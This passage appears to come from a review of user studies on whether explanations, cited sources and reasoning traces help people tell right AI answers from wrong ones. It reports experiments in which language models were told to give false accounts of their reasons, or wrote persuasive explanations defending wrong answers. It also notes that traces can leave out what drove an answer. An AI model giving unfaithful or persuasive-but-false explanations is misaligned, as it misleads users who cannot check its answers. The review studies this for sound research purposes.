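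The students' lower forecasts for new photographs may have been sensible, although Nourani and colleagues call them underestimates because they fell below the accuracy students had observed. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could do well on 40 photographs and then fail on dogs photographed indoors. No real classifier existed, so the forecasts could not be compared with its true accuracy on the new photographs. The students may have used an explanation to find a weakness that the answers did not show, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would do so correctly with a real system, where a heat-map may misrepresent what the classifier used.

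In the colour experiment, by contrast, ratings of wrong answers rose even though participants thought the explanations did not match the pictures. This may be because wrong answers had already left those ratings close to the bottom of the scale, whereas Nourani and colleagues' system was mostly right, so its ratings had further to fall. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) is consistent with this account, as it found that adding explanations lowered trust in a classifier that was 97 per cent accurate but made no difference to trust in one that was 3 per cent accurate.

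In an experiment on recognising activities in videos, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found that inaccurate explanations reduced users' performance and their agreement with the system, compared with accurate explanations or no explanations.

### Why maps helped in one experiment and not in another

Alipour's and Chandrasekaran's teams both studied visual question answering with attention maps and gave each participant 100 trials, so the amount of exposure cannot explain why only one team found a benefit. Exposure may matter more in Hase and Bansal's study, where students had 16 examples to learn from in the forward test and could not look back at them while predicting. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

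Feedback is a more promising explanation, but not a conclusive one. Participants in Alipour and colleagues' experiment saw the model's answers beside the pictures, so they could usually tell when it was wrong, with or without maps. Workers who got feedback in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment also learned when Vicki was wrong, yet explanations had no detectable additional effect. Much of a user's learning can come from seeing results, so an experiment that showed results only to the group that got explanations would greatly overstate the explanations' effect.

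The larger difference is in what people had to learn. Ranking four types of question is much easier than predicting individual answers, and being able to rank them may help little with those predictions. If the types are equally common, a user who always predicts that SVQA will be right is correct 65.6 per cent of the time. A user who knows its exact accuracy on each type would predict failure on counting questions, where the model is wrong more often than right, and success on the other three types. That user would be correct only 67.7 per cent of the time. For SOBERT, the same knowledge would not improve predictions at all, because the model is right more often than wrong on every type.

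A ranking could help Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers even less, because each saw only one question. They had to learn which pictures of umbrellas Vicki would get wrong, and knowing that it was better at colours than at counting would not have helped. People could therefore learn a system's general strengths from maps without getting better at predicting its individual answers. That knowledge can still help someone decide which jobs to give the system.

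The quality of the explanations probably matters too. SOBERT's maps were smoother than SVQA's and covered whole objects, while SVQA's were more scattered. For counting questions, participants called 17 per cent of SVQA's maps unhelpful, compared with 7 per cent of SOBERT's. But the two models also differed in accuracy, and the group without maps did worse with SOBERT than with SVQA, which may partly explain the larger gain from SOBERT's maps. None of the four main experiments used generated verbal explanations. Hong and Roth used them, and their participants' predictions barely improved.

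Small samples make all these comparisons uncertain. Alipour and colleagues had ten people in each group. Hase and Bansal's 39 complete or partial tests covered ten combinations of method and data, about four tests each. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals typically extended nine or ten points on either side of the estimate, so a real improvement of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

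Users' ratings of a system can also rise without any change in what they know about it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations for an optimisation tool raised overall trust scores whether they were given as rules, visuals or text, and across the formats they also raised ratings of reliability and competence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that visual explanations made users rate a system as more reliable (p = 0.005) but barely changed their ratings of its accuracy. Neither result shows whether users had learned where the system fails.

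A ranking has the opposite limitation, because a uniform halo effect would not change the order of the abilities. Alipour and colleagues did not ask participants how good they thought the models were overall, so people who saw maps could have learned the right order and still overestimated every ability.

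## Language-model answers shown with and without an explanation

People who ask a chatbot a question usually have one answer to judge and often cannot check it. Chatbot explanations are also written in sentences, whereas most of the studies of repeated use showed heat maps or lists of features. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers alone with the same answers followed by the kind of explanation ChatGPT gives by default. They define an explanation as details that support the answer, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it.

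### What ChatGPT users went by

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions in June 2024, when its latest model was GPT-4o. Each person got a general question, a health or legal question, and a math question, and thought aloud while sending ChatGPT as many messages as they liked.

ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants' final answers agreed with 33 of the right responses and 9 of the wrong ones. H − F is therefore about 0.28, a rough figure because there were so few wrong answers.

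Participants then repeated the tasks using suggested prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 repeated tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

Participants often mentioned explanations, contradictions and sources in their comments. One said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it, and another trusted it less after it answered simple questions inconsistently. Sources helped some participants recognize a wrong answer. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

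### The same answers with explanations, sources or both

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues published their design and analysis plan in advance and recruited 308 American adults online. Participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", supposedly a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Theta's answers varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once. Participants never learned whether Theta's answers were right.

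The researchers wrote factual questions and kept the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. They had ChatGPT write two explanations for each question, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. They made the answer-only version by deleting only the explanation.

The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's. The second-to-last column gives the share of final answers that were correct in the study, where Theta was right half the time. The last column gives what that share would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and participants behaved the same way. H − F and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

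| Presentation | Agreement with right answers (H) | Agreement with wrong answers (F) | H − F | Correct, Theta right half the time | Correct, Theta right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

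The values are negative because of the questions chosen. Most people's hunches about them were wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what they already believed. On ordinary questions, people shown answers without explanations would presumably do better.

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. For right answers without sources, the explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.60 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.002). For wrong answers, agreement rose by 4.6 points, but a difference of that size between two sets of 308 answers could be due to chance. With the answers with and without sources pooled, agreement rose from 73.2 to 79.9 per cent, which is less likely to be due to chance.

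H − F rose slightly, from −0.11 to −0.05, but this is poor evidence that explanations improved discrimination, because Kim and colleagues report that the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The pattern resembles that of the persuasive explanation in the earlier hypothetical example.

Participants' ratings changed much more than their answers did. Each cell below shows the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with an explanation. Neither version included sources.

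| Measure | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own final answer (1–7) | 4.55 → 5.26 | 4.92 → 5.47 |
| Theta's response offers good justification (1–7) | 2.58 → 5.52 | 2.81 → 5.51 |
| The response helps me decide (1–7) | 2.56 → 5.14 | 2.91 → 5.32 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% → 28.2% | 65.3% → 27.6% |

Adding an explanation raised confidence by about 0.45 standard deviations for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. It raised the rating for justification by about 1.7 standard deviations, but some rise was inevitable because an answer shown without an explanation contains no justification.

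Theta's users rated explanations almost the same for justification whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51), so on average they could not tell good explanations from bad ones. They had nothing to check the explanations against, whereas participants in the colour experiment could see the picture and rated the two kinds of explanation very differently.

When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). However, participants seldom opened the sources, and 189 of the 308 never did. H − F was about 0.19 when they opened a source, compared with −0.01 when they saw sources but didn't open any. People who click may be more careful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. The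 links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search engine Perplexity AI and found that all of them were real, relevant and generally accurate.

Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. But at the measured rates, adding the explanation leads to more correct decisions overall if Theta is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, and to fewer if it is right less often.

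### Explanations that contradicted their answers

When Kim and colleagues read through their material, they found that 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves:

- Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- It claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs.
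- It claimed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). They also rated the justification lower when the explanation was inconsistent (5.13 versus 5.59). Nineteen people mentioned contradictions when describing why they disagreed with Theta, and one worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50 per cent than to 66.

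A contradiction in the explanation helps because readers can find it without outside knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how much water a lung contains can still see that 83 is more than 64. The evidence against the answer is in the explanation itself, as with the list of six days in the bakery example. Still, about seven in ten participants accepted an answer that the text below it contradicted.

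The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which weakens the comparison. The inconsistent explanations belonged to three questions and the consistent ones to the other nine, and people may have found those three wrong answers easier to doubt regardless of the explanations. Kim and colleagues also write that participants relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations (69.7 per cent) than on wrong answers with none (73.2 per cent), but chance could account for the gap. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another experiment with an assistant called Theta, in which the consistency of its explanations affected secondary measures of reliance but not participants' accuracy.

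Even if the effect is real, it is evidence that explanations expose errors, not that they expose defects in a model's abilities. The Brazil explanation shows readers that the answer is wrong, but they would still have to work out whether Theta cannot divide, misunderstood "two-thirds" or wrote its answer before using the figures. Two of the three contradictions involve comparing numbers and the third involves an overlooked exception, so they don't point to one missing ability.

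The true cause may not have been a missing ability at all. To obtain the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was the correct one, so the model was defending an answer it had received from them. A participant who concluded that Theta was bad at arithmetic could easily have been mistaken. (Kim and colleagues say that the responses resembled those ChatGPT gave to the plain questions, so similar contradictions may well occur in ordinary use.)

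### Earlier experiments that disagree

The idea that explanations increase agreement with both right and wrong answers had already appeared in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020). They pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its help. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent and the two together 74.6 per cent.

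Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it more often would not by itself improve their decisions. Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84 per cent of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65 per cent. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every item whether they had been right. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to a confidence score, which is a harder test than adding it to an answer alone.

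For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that favoured the AI's verdict. For the logic questions, one of the researchers condensed arguments for the right options from a preparation book and made up arguments for the wrong ones. None of these explanations improved accuracy significantly. On beer reviews, participants were right 89 per cent of the time with confidence scores alone and 88 per cent with highlights as well. Also highlighting words that favoured the opposite verdict did no better. However, 70 per cent of participants who saw highlights chosen by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only confidence scores.

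Explanations barely changed average accuracy, but they raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, at least for beer reviews and logic questions. With book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less. They published the split between right and wrong AI answers only as a chart, so H − F cannot be calculated exactly. The results for wrong answers also rest on very few items, because the AI, at 84 per cent accuracy, got only 8 of 50 reviews wrong, and the LSAT set contained 7 wrong answers.

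González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favourable result a year later in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* Their system took questions that people had typed into Google, found a passage in Wikipedia and extracted a short answer from it. They hired 75 online workers for each of seven presentations and gave each worker 40 questions, half of which the system had answered correctly. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Because half of the answers were right, H − F equals twice the accuracy minus one.

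| What workers heard or read | Accuracy | H − F |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% | 0.14 |
| Spoken answer with confidence | 68.1% | 0.36 |
| The same with a spoken passage | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| The same with a spoken summary | 71.3% | 0.43 |
| The same with one spoken sentence | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Confidence and one sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| Confidence and a passage, on screen | 77.6% | 0.55 |

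The "explanations" were the sentence that contained the answer, the whole passage, or the researchers' one-sentence summary. Everyone who got one also got the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article, so the fair comparison for a spoken sentence is the group that heard the confidence, not the group that heard only the answer. Workers who heard the sentence were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that heard the confidence. Acceptance of wrong answers was 34 per cent rather than 40, and, judging from the accuracy figures, acceptance of right answers was about 85 per cent rather than about 76. The passage helped most on screen, but when workers had to listen to 30 or 40 seconds of it, they did no better than with the confidence alone.

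González and colleagues excluded questions where the system gave the right answer but took it from an irrelevant passage. Every right answer in the experiment therefore came with supporting evidence, which made it easier than in real use to recognise unsupported answers as wrong.

Workers still made mistakes, and tended to make them on the same questions. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence doesn't mention adoption, but it sounds plausible, and many workers accepted the answer. Evidence that was only plausible accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the cases that often misled people. In another case, the system gave the number of teams in baseball's National League as 30, quoting a sentence in which 30 was the total for two leagues "with 15 teams in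 each". Many workers accepted that too, although the quoted sentence contained the right answer, much as Theta's users accepted the answer about Brazil.

Workers' judgments of helpfulness did not reflect these differences well. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), at least 80 per cent of workers found the responses helpful in every presentation except the bare answer, and the figures for most of those presentations were similar. Half of the workers who got only the bare answer found it helpful.

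González and colleagues attribute the conflict with Bansal's results to the difference in tasks. Highlights in a review only mark text that readers can already see, and one cheerful phrase doesn't establish that the whole review is positive. When the task is to answer a factual question, a sentence from Wikipedia gives readers new information, and a single good one can be enough to determine the answer.

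But Theta's explanations also contained new information, and they helped much less. The likelier reason for the difference is the source of the text. People wrote the Wikipedia passages independently of the system's answers, so the passages often failed to support wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations to support whichever answer it was given, and participants found explanations for right and wrong answers equally convincing. Theta's sources, which people had written, helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, as González's passages did.

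### A benefit from explanations of logic questions

That account would predict little benefit from any explanation a language model writes, but a newer experiment contradicts it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions again, this time with a group that saw only the AI's predictions. Explanations written by a language model raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. When the prediction was wrong, the share of participants who answered correctly rose from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, above the 60 per cent that the AI achieved alone.

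Only a lower bound on H − F is available here. LSAT questions have several options, so a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer may still pick another wrong one, and the share of people who answered incorrectly therefore overstates F. Using that share for F, H − F is at least −0.10 for predictions alone and at least 0.37 with explanations. The exact gain from explanations is unknown, but it would disappear only if many people had switched from one wrong option to another.

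Explanations by experts raised accuracy much less in the same experiment, to only 55.5 per cent. This fits the null result of Bansal and colleagues, who also used arguments written by people on LSAT questions. It is less clear why the model's explanations worked so much better. It probably matters that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Theta's users, by contrast, would have needed to know the population of South America. The engineering problems that Palod and colleagues used also contained everything needed, but their participants could seldom check a solution, so the ability to check seems to depend on the reader as much as on the question.

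Even the participants who saw the model's explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. People can also rely on an explanation when better evidence is available. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had participants vet AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the claim had support. Participants worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. The explanations were also quick to use, but participants relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially with long answers. The study did not test answers shown without any support, so it does not show whether offering support is better than offering none.

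### Trust in the assistant behind the answer

The measures so far concern single answers. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) also asked participants about the assistant. They had 99 people imagine being news reporters who needed a headline and showed them suggestions from language models, either alone or with a justification before or after the headline. In some cases the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasons.

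Participants rated each response on whether it made sense, whether it helped them decide and whether they trusted the assistant. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect any of the three ratings (p = 0.86, 0.92 and 0.60). Most participants agreed with all the statements for all the responses, including those with false reasons.

When the same people ranked responses side by side, they placed responses with explanations above those without, and false explanations below ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can recognise misleading explanations when they can compare them with others, but not when they see one alone, which is how chatbots normally present them.

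The rankings are weaker evidence in favor of explanations than they look. The response without an explanation began by claiming that the assistant had thought carefully, and some participants said such claims made them distrustful. It may have ranked last because this claim irritated people. The researchers also did not establish that the ordinary explanations were faithful. They compared a model instructed to lie about its reasons with one that was not, but the second model may also have given reasons that did not affect its choice.

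The two studies asked about different things, so the flat ratings may not conflict with Kim and colleagues' large effects. An answer without an explanation has to score badly on offering good justification, but trust in the assistant was already close to 4 out of 5. Reporters can also judge a headline by reading it and hardly need an argument for it. H − F cannot be calculated from these ratings because a headline is not right or wrong in the way an answer about Brazil is.

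None of these experiments asked participants what the system could and could not do. Sharma and colleagues call one of their ratings "competence", but participants were rating the statement that the response made sense. Kim and colleagues note that they did not measure general perceptions of Theta. A participant who rejected Theta's answer about Brazil may have thought it was poor at everything, poor at fractions, or quite good at looking up populations, and the experiment would have recorded the same disagreement in each case.

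These conclusions about the system depend partly on what readers think an explanation is. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study thought ChatGPT's responses described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, often because the responses went step by step or cited sources. Three others strongly disagreed, including one who said ChatGPT was merely "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

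## Showing the model's reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is more likely than an ordinary explanation to describe how a model reached its answer, because the model writes the trace before the answer, but it can still leave out things that influenced the answer. Expressions of doubt and restarts in a trace might also let a reader tell when the model is having trouble.

### What products display and what users read

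Products show users different kinds of text under the label "thinking". DeepSeek R1 shows its full traces, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic apparently show summaries. OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce a readable commentary separate from the trace. Palod and colleagues suspect that the models may write this commentary after the answer. Some commercial chatbots instead display a short statement of what they will do for the user, such as being supportive.

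Not everyone reads reasoning traces. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 software engineers and engineering students about the traces that coding agents display, and interviewed four of them. Several said the traces were too long, and one admitted to being too lazy to read everything. Others turned reasoning on to improve the agent's output but ignored the trace. One interviewee compared the trace to an agent "talking to itself".

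The engineers became interested in the trace when something went wrong. One said the trace made the agent worse to use when its output was correct, but he needed to investigate the trace when the output contained errors. Another scanned a trace because the agent had returned nothing else.

People who open a trace only after finding a mistake can't have used it to find that mistake. They may still use it to work out what the agent got wrong, which is closer to what the exposure hypothesis is about. The survey did not test whether they identified the right cause. With 36 people, it gives a better idea of the range of habits than of how common each one is.

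Traces also take a lot of effort for people who do read them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), four groups of 25 people each rated one kind of text: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations of them, or algorithm-generated traces that were certain to be correct. The algorithm's traces were rated the easiest to follow and required relatively little mental effort.

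### Five ways of presenting the same answers

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a trace helps people judge an answer, because one group saw only R1's answers. The other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Each group had 25 of the high-school graduates described earlier. Each participant judged eight exam problems, half of which R1 had answered wrongly, and four of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to read carefully.

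The table gives the published acceptance rates. H − F and d' are calculated from them.

| Presentation | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F | d' | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 43.6% |
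| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.54 | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answers could barely tell right ones from wrong ones, as the researchers intended. People told them apart better with every kind of added text, and did as well with the full trace as with the arguments on both sides.

The abstract, however, calls traces and post-hoc explanations persuasive but not informative, because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and credits only the two-sided explanations with a real improvement in discrimination. The first claim is partly right for post-hoc explanations, since acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and by 3.8 points for wrong ones. But people who saw traces accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. The informative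 explanation had this same pattern in the hypothetical example used earlier to explain discrimination.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The introduction says that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, compared with answers alone. But the answer-only group had the highest false trust, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The paper also says that only people shown two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown answers alone. People shown the summary also did so, by smaller margins.

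The researchers may have drawn their conclusion by comparing the other presentations with the two-sided explanation, the reference in their statistical models. Traces do look worse in that comparison, since acceptance of wrong answers was 7.1 points higher with them. Traces also made people more willing to accept answers in general. The response criterion c, which is negative when people are inclined to accept, was −0.39 for traces, compared with −0.18 for answers alone and −0.19 for two-sided explanations. A trace therefore seems to have been both informative and persuasive, whereas the two-sided explanation was only informative.

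Whether the full trace or the two-sided explanation is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the model is wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, the two-sided explanation is preferable. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the model is right half the time, about 60 per cent of verdicts are correct with either presentation. If the model is right nine times in ten and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stay unchanged, 72.1 per cent of verdicts would be correct with the full trace, compared with 70.8 per cent with the post-hoc explanation, 66.3 per cent with the two-sided one and 59.0 per cent with the answer alone.

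### How much 25 people per group can show

Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments (the rates for answers alone and for two-sided explanations are consistent with 96 judgments from 24 people). H − F was 0.15 higher when the trace was shown, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.34 if all the judgments are treated as independent. The interval for two-sided explanations is almost the same. The experiment does not establish that either one improves discrimination, or that the two are equally good. The researchers would have needed more than 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

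The clearest change is in how often people accepted right answers, which rose by 14.6 points with traces (interval about 2 to 28 points). Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's eight judgments are related and there were several comparisons to choose from.

Palod and colleagues also fitted models that allow for variation between people and problems. In these models, accuracy was higher with two-sided explanations than with answers alone (p = 0.032). But a simpler comparison in the same appendix gives an interval of −2.6 to 17.0 points for that difference. Allowing for variation between people and problems usually makes such an estimate less certain, so the simpler interval seems safer to rely on. In the models, the odds of judging correctly were also almost the same with a trace as with two-sided explanations (an odds ratio of 1.01), which is a further reason to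 doubt that only the two-sided explanations helped.

### Traces that readers found unhelpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen more than the answer said whether the extra text had helped them understand how the model reached that answer. They said yes for 56.5 per cent of traces, 64.0 per cent of summaries, 72.4 per cent of two-sided explanations and 83.0 per cent of post-hoc explanations. DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations, which had the highest figure, without any information about how R1 had reached its answers.

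The published percentages for traces can be turned back into counts, and these suggest where the better discrimination came from.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.04 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.30 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. When they did not, they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they rejected most of the wrong ones. The same calculation for summaries gives 0.12 and 0.14, so summaries don't show this contrast. One possible reason is that readers take R1's hesitations and repetitions as a warning, and a model summarizing the trace removes them. If so, companies that display summaries leave out the part of the trace that helps people catch errors.

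This is only a guess based on small numbers. Participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

Traces also seem to be more useful to people who don't immediately know the answer to a problem. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 58.9 per cent with the trace. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, it was 47.4 per cent with the answer alone and 61.7 per cent with the trace. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were more accurate with the answer alone (80.0 per cent) than with the trace (63.6 per cent), but they made few of the judgments.

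Readers of the two-sided explanations had a different difficulty, which was telling possible mistakes from actual ones. In the paper's example, R1 has solved an integral correctly, and DeepSeek V3 has to argue that it might be wrong. V3 lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without evidence that R1 made any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation has to notice that the case for the answer describes steps in the solution, while the case against it describes only mistakes that could have happened.

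### Finding the wrong step

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could find the faulty step in a model's reasoning, a more demanding task than accepting or rejecting its answer. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and kept 27 problems that it had answered correctly in all six. For nine of these, they inserted a single error into some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for the error.

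The simplest format with reasoning was a series of steps. In the others, GPT-5 wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller ones, or filled in a template from earlier solutions. One format showed the majority answer from several attempts, with a score for how often the attempts agreed.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound texts | Wrong step found | Would rely on it (1–5) |
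|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Simple steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority of attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but verify reasoning better with simple steps. For example, the plan got the most votes for overall preference, though only 13 to the simple steps' 11. Yet people found the wrong step in it less often than in the simple steps, and slightly less often than in the direct answer. The format with smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate. That opinion was reasonable, since people located 90.5 per cent of its errors, though they also raised the most false alarms with it.

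The differences in false alarms are too small to rely on. Each person saw each format only once in this task, and the highest and lowest rates are consistent with 5 false alarms in 24 trials and 2 in 26. The gap in finding the wrong step is harder to dismiss, since the rates are consistent with people finding it in 21 of 22 errors with simple steps and 12 of 21 with the plan. But the researchers put errors into the factual problems in only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the mix of errors differed between formats.

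The researchers displayed even the "direct answer" as steps, although GPT-5 wrote it without instructions to reason. They could insert an error into it, and participants found that error in 60 per cent of cases. The study can therefore compare ways of laying out reasoning, but it can't measure what reasoning adds to a bare answer. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats. A false number would stand out to anyone who had just read the correct one in another version, an advantage ordinary users seldom have.

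People also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The template format had the lowest score, although its readers were the most likely to notice a change of approach. If readers of the same text can't agree on its decisive step, they will probably also disagree about which ability the model lacked when that step went wrong.

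### Missing steps and confident wording

A trace can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park (not the Park whose team built PJ-X), Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to judge one item each. Every item had a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, wrote sound reasoning, which the researchers either left alone or damaged by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

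The workers first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The last question makes the study relevant to competence because it concerns future cases, not just the one shown. Half of the verdicts matched the situation's label in the source dataset, and half contradicted it.

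| Reasoning | Error reported, verdict matches label | Error reported, verdict contradicts label | Trust (1–7), verdict matches label | Trust (1–7), verdict contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Step removed | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. Workers rated their trust at 3.02 for a system that invented a detail and reached the expected verdict, but only 1.97 for one that reasoned soundly to the opposite verdict. This may be reasonable, since a system whose moral judgments you disagree with is a poor adviser however well it argues. But bad reasoning still lowered trust by up to 1.4 points when the verdict was the expected one, so the abstract's claim that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws"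 in the reasoning is too strong.

Judging from the table, disagreement with a verdict seems to have made people readier to report errors in the reasoning, but not much better at recognising them. When the verdict contradicted the label, workers reported more errors in the damaged reasoning, but also in the sound reasoning. The gap between damaged and sound reasoning was 51 points with expected verdicts and 55 points with unexpected ones when the damage was a contradiction, and 27 and 21 points when it was a removed step. Park and colleagues also suggest a different interpretation, that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less.

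Removed steps were the hardest errors to notice. With both kinds of verdict combined, workers reported an error in 39.4 per cent of cases with a removed step, compared with 69.0 per cent for contradictions and 66.3 per cent for invented details. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were also the most common fault when the researchers examined reasoning by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people often leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

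This counts against the exposure hypothesis. A system without colour vision can name a false colour, which readers have some chance of noticing, or it can never mention colour. In the second case the only sign of the defect is an omission, and readers in this study noticed omissions least.

Wording had a smaller effect. The researchers rewrote some of the reasoning with confident words such as "definitely" and some with hedges such as "might". Workers reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases with hedged wording, 47.0 per cent with neutral wording and 40.5 per cent with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues say that confident language suppresses error detection, but the averages are low enough that they must include cases where the reasoning was sound. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest where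 a step was missing.

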